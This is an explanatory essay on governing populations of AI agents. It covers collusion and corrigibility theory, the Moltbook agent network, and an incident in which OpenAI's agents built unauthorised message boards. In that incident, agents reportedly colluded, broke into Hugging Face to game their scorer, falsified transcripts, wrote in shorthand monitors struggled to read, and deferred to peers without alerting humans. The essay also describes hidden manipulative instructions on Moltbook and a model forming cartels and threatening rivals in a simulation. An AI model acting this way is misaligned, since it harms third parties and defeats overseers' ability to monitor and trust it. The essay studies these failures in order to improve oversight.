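# Governing Societies of AI Agents: Institutions, Monitoring and Norms against Collusion and Harm

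## What agent societies are and how they go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions over many steps with tools and little human direction. It might run code, send email, place orders or edit a document, and the result of each step shapes the next. An agent society is a population of such agents that interact repeatedly through messages, shared files, markets or another common environment. Governing an agent society means keeping the behaviour of the whole population within acceptable bounds, which is a separate task from making each agent follow its instructions.

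### How agents come to form a society

People deliberately set up some groups of agents. The AI Village, a long-running experiment by the research initiative AI Digest, gives its agents a shared goal, their own virtual computers, a group chat, email and Google Docs. It began with four agents running two hours a day and now has 27 running eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

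Messages are the most visible link between agents, but there are others. One agent may read a file that another left in a code repository, even if nobody planned a channel between them. In a market, one seller's agent can react to another's by watching prices alone. Many agents in a population may also be copies of a single model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers can duplicate software easily and so spread the huge cost of training over millions of instances. Copies tend to respond alike to the same situation, which helps them work together but also means that whatever makes one misbehave may make the rest misbehave too.

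In 2025 Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, but that changed quickly. Kozobarich describes a shift of attention from single agents to teams whose members are supposed to delegate to one another and review one another's work. Developers now train agents to work in such groups. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that OpenAI trains agents to serve as subagents under an orchestrating agent, and that three of the most prominent safety incidents of the preceding year involved groups of agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects the next populations to mix agents of different people and organisations, which will negotiate prices, make bookings and shortlist applications, mostly without a person watching.

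### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of agent societies by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the two failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without this training failed twice. Those were older GPT-3.5 models, but newer models also miscoordinate. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'* describes a trial with 50 agents in which four spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

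Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome, among agents whose goals partly differ, where another outcome would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. This includes both war and the overfishing of a lake. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark they cite, Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage a shared fishery, a common pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

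Collusion is the opposite problem, which Hammond and colleagues define as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. More specifically, it is cooperation at the expense of others or of the rules, between agents whose designers or deployers meant them to compete or work independently. This is broader than the usual meaning in economics and law, where collusion is secretive and generally breaks some law or standard. Under this definition, agents can collude openly, without breaking any law, and without intent, which is hard to ascribe to a simple pricing algorithm.

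Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate, as when two sellers' agents exchange messages and agree on a price. Tacit collusion involves no agreement or messages. Each agent reacts to what the others visibly do, and a high price holds because the others match any cut. In a much-cited example, many German petrol stations took up adaptive pricing software from 2017. Margins over wholesale prices then rose by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% in non-monopoly markets, which Hammond and colleagues take as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted to collude. The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not work well for AI agents, since two copies of one model can arrive at the same price simply because they are the same model, without exchanging messages or reacting to each other.

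Under this definition, nearly identical behaviour can be teamwork or collusion, depending on whether the people in charge wanted the agents to work together and whether anyone is harmed. Suppose several coding agents leave bug reports in a shared file so that the others don't have to find the same faults again. This is ordinary teamwork, because the people in charge wanted a joint result and nobody loses by it. It is collusion if agents share test answers in the same way when their developer wanted each to take the test alone, to learn what it can do unaided. The scores then mislead everyone who relies on them.

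Sharing bug reports would count as collusion if the task were a test in which each agent had to find the bugs by itself, because the reports would give away the answers. So the content of a message is not enough to show whether agents are colluding. That also depends on what the people who set the task wanted, and if they never made that clear, the definition doesn't give a clear answer. Anyone who tries to detect collusion in real logs faces this problem.

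### Why good agents do not guarantee a good group

Suppose every agent in a population behaves well when its developer tests it. The argument that this leaves the behaviour of the population open has four premises:

1. A well-aligned agent serves its principal (the person or firm it acts for), and principals want different things. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user is happy. Once everyone has such an assistant, nobody can get a table.
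2. What it makes sense for an agent to do depends on what it expects the others to do, so conduct that an agent shows alone may change in company.
3. A group can have abilities, or cause harms, that no member has or causes. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues recount, a capable but strict model and a weaker but laxer one together completed a harmful coding task 43% of the time, against less than 3% for either alone. Harm can also build up slowly: Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, describes swarms of fairly low-risk agents that become harmful only over time and in the aggregate.
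4. Developers test agents mostly one at a time.

A clean record for each agent therefore does not guarantee that the group will behave well. One counterexample is enough to show this, and *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) constructs one for corrigibility, the property of accepting human correction, including a shutdown. This counterexample does not show how often groups of good agents go bad.

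Agrawal and colleagues start from a single-agent model introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). The agent can act at once, shut itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Shutting off is worth zero, and the agent is unsure what the action is worth to the human. If it waits, a human with perfect judgement will stop the action when it is harmful and allow it when it is useful, so waiting is worth at least as much as acting. The agent counts as corrigible when it estimates that waiting is at least as good as both alternatives. Humans make mistakes, though, which makes waiting less attractive. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how erratic the human's choices are. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. It defers as long as it is unsure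 enough relative to how badly it expects the human to choose.

Then they add more agents. A group counts as corrigible if "everyone waits" is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice, and if there is no equilibrium in which some agent does better by acting or shutting off than by waiting. Their illustration has two nations, each with an AI system that watches for cyber threats. Both systems detect a danger to the undersea cable network. The first number in each cell is the payoff to A's system and the second the payoff to B's:

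| | B acts | B waits | B shuts off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A shuts off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

When B's system is absent (the last column), A's system gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so it waits. It is corrigible on its own, and so is B's. If both wait, each gets 6 and neither has a reason to change. But if A's system expects B's to act, it gets 2 for waiting and 3 for acting, so it acts too. Both acting is therefore also an equilibrium, which makes the group incorrigible by the definition.

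"Incorrigible" here means only that a bad equilibrium exists alongside the good one. With these payoffs, a system does better to act rather than wait only if it puts the chance that the other will act above two in three, so a lot depends on what the systems have reason to expect of each other.

Corrigibility can also fail without rivalry between the nations. In the paper's main theorem, both agents and the human always receive the same payoff, and the result depends on how the values of the two actions combine. If the actions' joint value is the sum of their separate values, corrigibility carries over to the group, for any number of agents. Small departures from the sum can break it. For example, when σ = β = 1, an agent waits as long as it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects 0.4 waits when alone. But if the two actions together are worth 0.15 more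 than the sum of their separate values and the other agent acts, this agent's own action adds 0.55, and it no longer waits. Agrawal and colleagues prove the failures only for two agents with fixed beliefs who choose simultaneously. They leave open whether a larger population would do worse or better, and what communication would change.

### How much better agents would help

Even so, the incidents so far give some support to the view that better-aligned agents would remove most of the danger. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Anderson, who stresses the group side of the affair, concedes that the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. He also reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, formed illegal cartels and threatened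 rivals in a simulated business contest. Anthropic traced this behaviour to particular parts of the model's training and left them out for a later version. The behaviour then disappeared, so a change to a single model fixed a group failure.

More capable models may fix some of these failures but not others. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want and greater skill may make things worse. Kozobarich similarly distinguishes better workers from better workplaces. In one AI Village episode, the agents hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it did not exist, they treated the correction as gaslighting and cited their logs, which showed only that they had searched.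 Better models would presumably invent fewer documents, but they might still treat agreement within the group as evidence.

The reply is strongest when a single owner can retrain every agent in the population, which no one can do when the agents belong to strangers. For populations of that second kind, Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue for governing the environment that agents share. They imagine a hundred fishing captains who hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten who carry on return with a catch. Because ignoring the warning was rewarded, fewer may turn back next time. Law, reputation and norms give people some reason for restraint, and Bariach and Law argue that agents have nothing of the kind yet. They grant that safer agents make a population safer, but they want equally serious investment in the conditions and incentives under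 which agents interact, so that the population as a whole can withstand its bad actors.

The parable assumes that restraint means giving something up and that nobody punishes the ten boats. Both assumptions are plausible for agents that compete for money, but less so for a team of subagents inside one firm.

### Rules for software agents

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz (1995) asked how a designer could keep many robots or programs out of one another's way without a central controller or constant negotiation. They proposed social laws, which are restrictions, fixed before the agents start, on which actions an agent may take in which situation. The standard example is traffic rules for mobile robots. A useful law is strict enough to prevent collisions but still lets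 every robot reach its goals, provided the others also obey it. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that finding a useful law is, in general, computationally hard. The idea is still in use, and *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) lists "hybrid social laws" for humans and AI among its research directions.

Patterns of behavior can also emerge without anyone designing them. A convention is a pattern that each member follows because the others do, such as driving on the left. A norm is a shared standard, and when a member breaks it, others notice and may punish them.

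The 1995 kind of social law assumes that agents will obey it. That is reasonable for robots that one firm programs, but much less so for agents built on language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites simulations in which leading models chose blackmail and deception while acknowledging that they were violating policy. So whoever makes a rule also has to decide how to enforce it.

Regimentation makes the forbidden act technically impossible. For the agents that shared their test answers, this would mean giving each one its own file system. Enforcement leaves the act possible but attaches a sanction, such as a fine, a suspension or a loss of access. The developer would keep the shared file, read it, and suspend any agent that copied from it. Revision changes the rule itself. If the agents also used the file to report that the test was broken, the developer could open a separate channel for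 such reports.

Regimentation needs no judge, but it blocks only the routes its designers thought of, and it tends to block harmless uses along with harmful ones. Enforcement can reach acts that nobody foresaw in detail, but it depends on someone noticing them and on the penalty affecting how agents behave. Whether penalties affect a language model's behaviour is an empirical question. Revision needs a person or body with the authority to change the rules. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, together with someone or something that applies them.

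In practice, those who govern agents have four tools. They can test agents in groups before release. They can shape the environment through a market's borders, the incentives inside it or the conventions that agents pick up. They can monitor what agents do and what they write to one another. And they can impose sanctions through an operator, a public rulebook, other agents or a court. Sanctions require attribution, which means establishing which agent, and which person or firm behind it, caused a joint outcome. Even to shut an agent down, Joseph explains in Harvard Magazine, someone must trace the harmful act to an agent, find the hardware it runs on and the party responsible, and have a way to force that hardware off.

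## Moltbook, a public network with few rules

Moltbook is an online forum, laid out like Reddit, where only AI agents are supposed to post while people watch. Hindustan Times' *Meta Platforms to acquire AI social network Moltbook for Agentic AI chops* reports that Matt Schlicht, the head of an AI shopping startup, built it in a weekend by prompting an AI system to write the code. It opened on 28 January 2026, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days, according to Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). The agents belonged to many people, so no single owner could retrain them all.

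### How agents joined and what they posted

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into an assistant on its owner's computer. It can open local files, run commands and connect to messaging apps. The owner sets the agent's personality in text files and can add "skills", which are instructions for particular tasks. Moltbook was one such skill. According to Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026), owners directed their agents to join and then confirmed the registration by email and a post on X.

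From then on, the agent fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and followed it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the interval as about four hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February. Whoever ran the site could therefore change what every agent did by editing that one file.

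Moltbook became famous for a few posts in which agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published a manifesto calling for a "total purge" of humans. Most of the traffic was duller. Zerhoudi's team, based mainly at the University of Passau, collected 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. It found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads and that about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them. The chess community did not discuss chess. One general community held 63.4% of all posts, and 64.1% of those were automated messages for minting cryptocurrency tokens, or about four in ten posts on the whole site.

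### How many agents, and how many people

By early February the site claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents, Fortune (2026) reported. The security company Wiz had found the site's database open to outsiders, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that it listed 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site did not prevent one person from registering agents in bulk or check that an "agent" was an AI system. Wiz concluded that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots.

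The Passau team came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of them to a single agent each, and inferred that there were no bot farms. However, Wiz looked at all registrations at the end of January, while the Passau team looked at about 108,000 profiles that it collected up to 9 March. One person could also have opened many of the linked X accounts, since about 71% had neither a profile picture nor a description and the median account had no followers. Li found that four Moltbook accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the early weeks, almost all on one day and often within seconds of one another.

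The number of accounts that posted is a better guide to the size of this society than the number that registered. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 accounts that posted over 40 days, about 8% of the 1.5 million registered. It remains unclear how many people were behind those accounts.

The site now belongs to Meta, which announced the purchase in March 2026 and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, a month earlier. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* reports that Meta executive Vishal Shah said existing users could stay for the time being and praised Moltbook's registry, in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners".

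### Manipulation, spam and human steering

Within four days of the launch, Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, had set up a tool to collect Moltbook's data and made a first risk assessment. Their report covered 19,802 posts and rated the situation critical. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* reports that nearly 20% of the posts they analysed were about cryptocurrency or AI-driven finance, and that more than 2% of the content contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate other agents. Experiments and manipulation dominated at first, and spam and cryptocurrency grew later. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) collected 68,228 posts up to 9 February and discarded 58% of them as token-minting spam.

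A larger study, *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), produced a more alarming figure. It used a language model to sort 228,684 posts and classed 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were "manipulative", a class that included flattery, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. Human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this class, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad. The figure for posts classed as malicious, which included scams and attempts to collect passwords, is firmer because a security specialist reviewed them by hand. These made up 1.48% of the total, or 3,378 posts in 17 days. Many appeared in ordinary discussions of how agents work, where other agents were likely to read them.

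Li tried to estimate from timing alone how much of this activity was the agents' own. An agent that follows its checklist should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person will prompt it at irregular times. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li classed accounts with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

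The measure can misclassify agents because the site shortened the checking interval in the middle of Li's two-week window. An agent that posted at every check, every four hours for five days and then every half hour for five more, would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced even if nobody had intervened. Li offers a 44-hour shutdown in early February as a separate test, arguing that accounts with irregular timing came back first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that the regular agents resumed before their owners stepped in. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* estimates from posting patterns and profile disclosures that people steered only 15–20% of active posters. That may well be too low, since an owner who steers an agent in secret won't disclose it. The true share could lie anywhere in this wide range.

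The evidence about the famous posts is better. Li traced six themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. The habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instructions. Riegler similarly says people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave that way. Even an agent that nobody prompts follows a personality file its owner wrote, so "autonomous" here means only that no one was steering the agent at that moment.

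### What the few rules achieved

Moltbook did add some rules, and the Passau team used archived copies of the instruction files to compare behaviour before and after each change. On 8 February the site limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Nearly all of the drop was in comments. First-day posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, still above the supposed limit of three.

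On 14 February a new line in the instructions told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in the general community. Such posts fell by 83%, from about 24,000 a day to 4,200. But the site's total traffic was also falling, so their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. By the week before 25 February, the share had fallen to 15.1%. On 25 February the site began requiring agents to solve a puzzle before a post became visible, and it also relaxed its advice on whom to follow. The share rose to 53.1% in the following week. Because both changes were made on the same day, it is unclear which of them caused the increase.

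Milder advice, such as telling agents to upvote good posts, had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work on these agents and gentle guidance doesn't. The cap on new agents supports this better than the cryptocurrency rule does, because that rule was only a sentence in a file.

The evidence is mixed on whether the agents could have kept order among themselves. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they picked up the norms of their communities and objected when others broke them. The Passau data suggest that such objections were rare or had little backing. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and open disagreement made up 0.01% of the links between comments and earlier messages.

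### Sixty-four questions about OpenClaw

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) tries to identify what was missing. It covers OpenClaw and the services around it, including Moltbook, payment systems and ClawHub. ClawHub is a public library of skills, to which attackers had uploaded 1,184 malicious ones. The paper assesses this system using the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every lasting society must perform four functions.

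| Function | What a society must do | Human institutions | Checks met, out of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptation | Obtain resources and make them usable | Markets, investment | 5 |
| Goal attainment | Set common goals and mobilise people for them | Government, legislation | 3 |
| Integration | Coordinate members and settle conflicts | Courts, citizenship | 3 |
| Latency | Preserve values and pass them on | Families, schools | 1 |

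Ruan divides each function into four again, which gives sixteen cells. Integration, for example, contains one cell for membership and enforcement and another for courts and the interpretation of rules. Each cell then faces four yes-or-no checks:

- Does it have the necessary infrastructure?
- Does some mechanism actually operate?
- Does it coordinate with other cells?
- Does it rest on written values or standards?

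A "yes" on a check requires public evidence of a dedicated mechanism that someone has used for governance. OpenClaw met 12 of the 64 checks, or 19%. Nine of these concerned infrastructure, three concerned working mechanisms, and none concerned coordination or written values. The enforcement cell scored two out of four because ClawHub scanned skills for malware and could hide suspect ones. The cell for courts scored zero, and Ruan compares this to a city with police but no courts.

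The paper's summary overstates the result when it says that "at most" 19% of the checks were met. The paper's stricter count gives 17%, but its more generous one gives 30%, and it elsewhere calls the total a lower bound because some mechanisms may exist without public documentation. Two raters who scored the checks separately agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that people can apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't show whether the 64 checks are the right ones to use.

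### Is a theory of human society a fair yardstick?

Parsons assumed that people largely absorb their society's values and that the parts of a society tend to fit together. Ruan concedes that agents built to deceive would treat institutions as obstacles, and therefore uses Parsons's theory to list what to build rather than to predict how agents will behave. Ruan also accepts that a different theory would have produced a different list.

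A more serious difficulty is that software can perform some of these functions in places the checks don't cover. Ruan gives the cell for family and socialisation a zero, arguing that nothing in the ecosystem prepares new agents for shared spaces. But an agent arrives with dispositions that the model's developer trained into it and a personality file from its owner, which provide some preparation, though perhaps not enough. Moltbook could also change every newcomer's conduct overnight by adding a limit, which no school or family can do.

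The score also lacks a comparison, because Ruan applied the full set of checks only to this ecosystem. We don't know whether a well-run forum for people would score 30% or 90%.

Some of the gaps matter even if agents are very unlike people, because their owners are people. If ClawHub hides a harmless skill by mistake, the skill's author has a real grievance and no formal way to appeal. The lack of a court to hear that appeal would be a fault under almost any theory. The diagnosis is useful as a checklist of such gaps, each argued on its merits, but much less useful as a percentage.

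### Could such a network serve as a laboratory?

Tim Dasey, who writes about AI and education, suggests in *AI Without a Leash (2 of 3)* that Moltbook is probably most valuable for studying how agents behave together and what governance improves that behaviour. Operators of similar, specialised networks could test new agents before anyone trusts them with more important tasks. They could also nudge the agents towards good behaviour and watch for warning signs, especially agents talking in a language people can't understand.

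*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) placed agents on Moltbook under different sets of rules, one of which required the agent to act on its own judgement without waiting for a human. The study controlled the instructions given to its own agents, but not who ran the other accounts. If people are steering some unknown share of those accounts, a reply that looks like one agent's response to another may be a person's joke. Dasey complains that heavily guided agents had become "sockpuppets".

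Nudging runs into the problem of the 25 February changes. A proper experiment would change one rule at a time for half of the agents and compare the two halves. Meta could do this on Moltbook, but outside researchers can only wait for the rules to change and measure what follows.

Dasey reports that agents set up encrypted channels, and claims about secret languages were among the six themes that Li traced. But Li searched for keywords, which finds agents that talk about a secret language, not agents that use one. It also remained unclear whether those claims started with agents or with people.

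Moltbook's hardest fault to excuse is that it involved real money and real accounts. The Passau team found 12,470 Ethereum addresses in the posts and confirmed transactions for 3,529 of them. Private messages between agents contained working credentials for other services. When an agent fails in these conditions, its owner may lose money or data, and so may people who never agreed to take part. Dasey acknowledges all this but still thinks the experiment was necessary, because otherwise agent societies would develop inside companies where outsiders can't study them. The number of independent studies that appeared within months supports him on that point.

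A safer version would use play money, cut the agents off from outside accounts and check who controls each one, much as controlled group tests and markets with controlled borders do. Moltbook's registry would help only with the last of these, and it wouldn't show whether an agent or its owner wrote a post. The safer version would also miss much of the abuse seen on Moltbook, which came from people who hoped to profit from tokens and would have little reason to join a network that uses play money.

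## The message boards of OpenAI's agents and the monitoring of communication

Moltbook's agents talked on a site that a person had built for them. In the summer of 2026, the public learned that since at least May, OpenAI's agents had repeatedly set up their own message boards without permission while working on tasks the company had given them.

### The wiki and the July board

One of these boards appeared in mid-June on an obscure German wiki. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, relays the findings of outside researchers, who counted about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had to look things up on the internet, which they were allowed to read but not write to. On the wiki they asked one another for answers, pooled results and exchanged ways around their restrictions. The activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company had stepped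 in.

Far more evidence exists about a board that agents set up in July. Most of it comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them improvised a shared message board. OpenAI had wanted each agent to work in isolation, so this was collusion even when the messages contained ordinary technical help.

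About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two numbers. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* attributes the hack to roughly 1,200 agents but later gives the correct figure of 700. Most of the other 500 agents had presumably stopped running by the time the attack began, rather than declined to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% joined.

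The agents were mostly trying to fool the program that scored their test. They had already worked out the answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answers the wrong way. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how the scorer worked. But OpenAI did not check transcripts this way, and according to METR the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

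### Which safeguards were off, and what people noticed

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company deliberately turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products for these tests, to measure the most its models could do. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that its products use, and without a feature in which a second model reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. Anderson describes the change more broadly, writing that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring systems.

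Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, is a different case. OpenAI had concentrated it on coding agents used inside the company rather than on research runs like this one. So the company removed one safeguard on purpose and had never fully extended the other. Ordinary security monitoring of the network stayed on, and staff had several chances to act on what they saw:

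| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Agents went on using the board in June |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test whose agents were using an improvised board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
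| 19–20 July | Another alert led to evidence that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

The new board appeared the day after the tests resumed. OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the board and its messages as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

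OpenAI also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company improved its ability to spot this behaviour after it knew what to look for. More importantly, when an alert did arrive on 27 June, people investigated it, found the board and let the test continue.

### What the records showed

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To check how complete these were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Based on this check, METR estimates that the agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that it has slightly over 90%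 of the agents' activity on the board.

This was enough to reconstruct who had proposed what and how work passed from one agent to another. One long-running agent inherited the notes of the board's founder and handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The messages alone could not have established who did what, because any agent could post under any name.

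The records also have weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how the behaviour arose in training. It could also remove non-public information, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

A more worrying weakness is that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. About 7% of the transcripts contain false entries, though all those METR found were small tests. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless those logs are different from the transcripts METR received. Expecting their transcripts to be read did not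 deter these agents from cheating, and it gave some of them a reason to try to falsify the evidence.

No agent in the transcripts alerted a human. METR's search found only three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it.

### Why so many agents joined in

One explanation, which Anderson thinks the public evidence supports, is that the group made its members behave worse. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent confirmed that a break-in was possible. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". Others gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the rest. But the group could also restrain its members. When an agent asked the board whether it could email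 a researcher to request private data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

A second explanation is that agents already inclined to cheat found one another. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from this set. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to end up on the board. This is good evidence of which agents came to the board, but weaker evidence of why they acted as they did once there. An agent that is only trying to cheat on its own test has no obvious reason to wreck that test to help others.

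Training may have taught the agents to defer to their peers. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." In OpenAI's subagent training, models exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI believes that this habit carried over to situations where the tool was unavailable, and that training then rewarded the improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

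The agents' stated motives only modestly support this explanation. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. But a trained habit of deference may not appear in an agent's reasoning, and METR did not check the classifications closely.

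A randomised experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would give copies of one model either a solvable or an impossible task. Some copies would see a board full of cheating, some a board with harmless messages, and some no board. If the group corrupts its members, even copies with solvable tasks should cheat more after reading the cheating board. If the board only brings cheats together, it should make little difference once the tasks are equally hard. Researchers would then repeat the experiment with a version of the model that had never learned to work with subagents. If training plays a role, that version should be less willing to follow requests from peers.

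The Decoder reports that METR's proposals for future investigations include a similar attempt to trace misconduct to particular training runs. But the model that about 95% of the attackers ran on may be unavailable to investigators. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told METR that even its own researchers could not use it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

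On present evidence, impossible tasks best explain which agents came to the board, and peer influence best explains the scale of what followed. The training explanation is compatible with both because it concerns why the agents were so easy to influence. It rests mostly on OpenAI's review of its own training, which outsiders have not checked.

### What a monitoring rule would have to settle

Whichever explanation is right, someone should have been reading what the agents wrote to one another. A rule requiring this would have to cover any place where one agent can leave something that another can read. A list of approved channels would have missed both boards, because nobody had intended either place for conversations between agents. Such places include almost every shared file and website, so it makes more sense to monitor each agent's actions and reasoning wherever it works. OpenAI now aims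 to do this for every model connected to tools. But Anderson points out that a monitor that examines agents one at a time can miss a harmful plan whose parts look innocent. Someone also has to compare the agents with one another. Clark favours open, auditable channels, which would make that easier, though agents could still improvise others.

People can't read all of the agents' transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), and even METR left most of the reading to AI systems, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Automated alerts therefore have to go to a person with the authority to stop the agents. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the most severe alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty is now a reason to stop, whereas on 27 June staff let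 the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. However, false alarms will interrupt legitimate work, and if there are too many, staff may start to dismiss alerts.

The messages on the July board were mostly in English, but in a shorthand so dense that METR's investigators could not work out parts of it. Other agents often understood it at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model with similar tasks. The board also held more than 5,800 files, of which METR could decode about three quarters. An operator can require plain language on official channels and treat anything unreadable as grounds for a pause. Penalising agents in training whenever a monitor flags a message is riskier because, as Anderson warns, they may learn to hide the behaviour. Training that rewards brief messages also tends to make behaviour harder to see. Readable messages also need reliable names on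 them. Late in the incident, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation, and an operator could provide such signatures from the start.

Material in a shared environment that misleads one copy of a model may also mislead a monitor built on the same model. Anderson therefore wants monitors to be different models, ideally from a separately developed family. Two monitors that each miss one bad message in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same messages.

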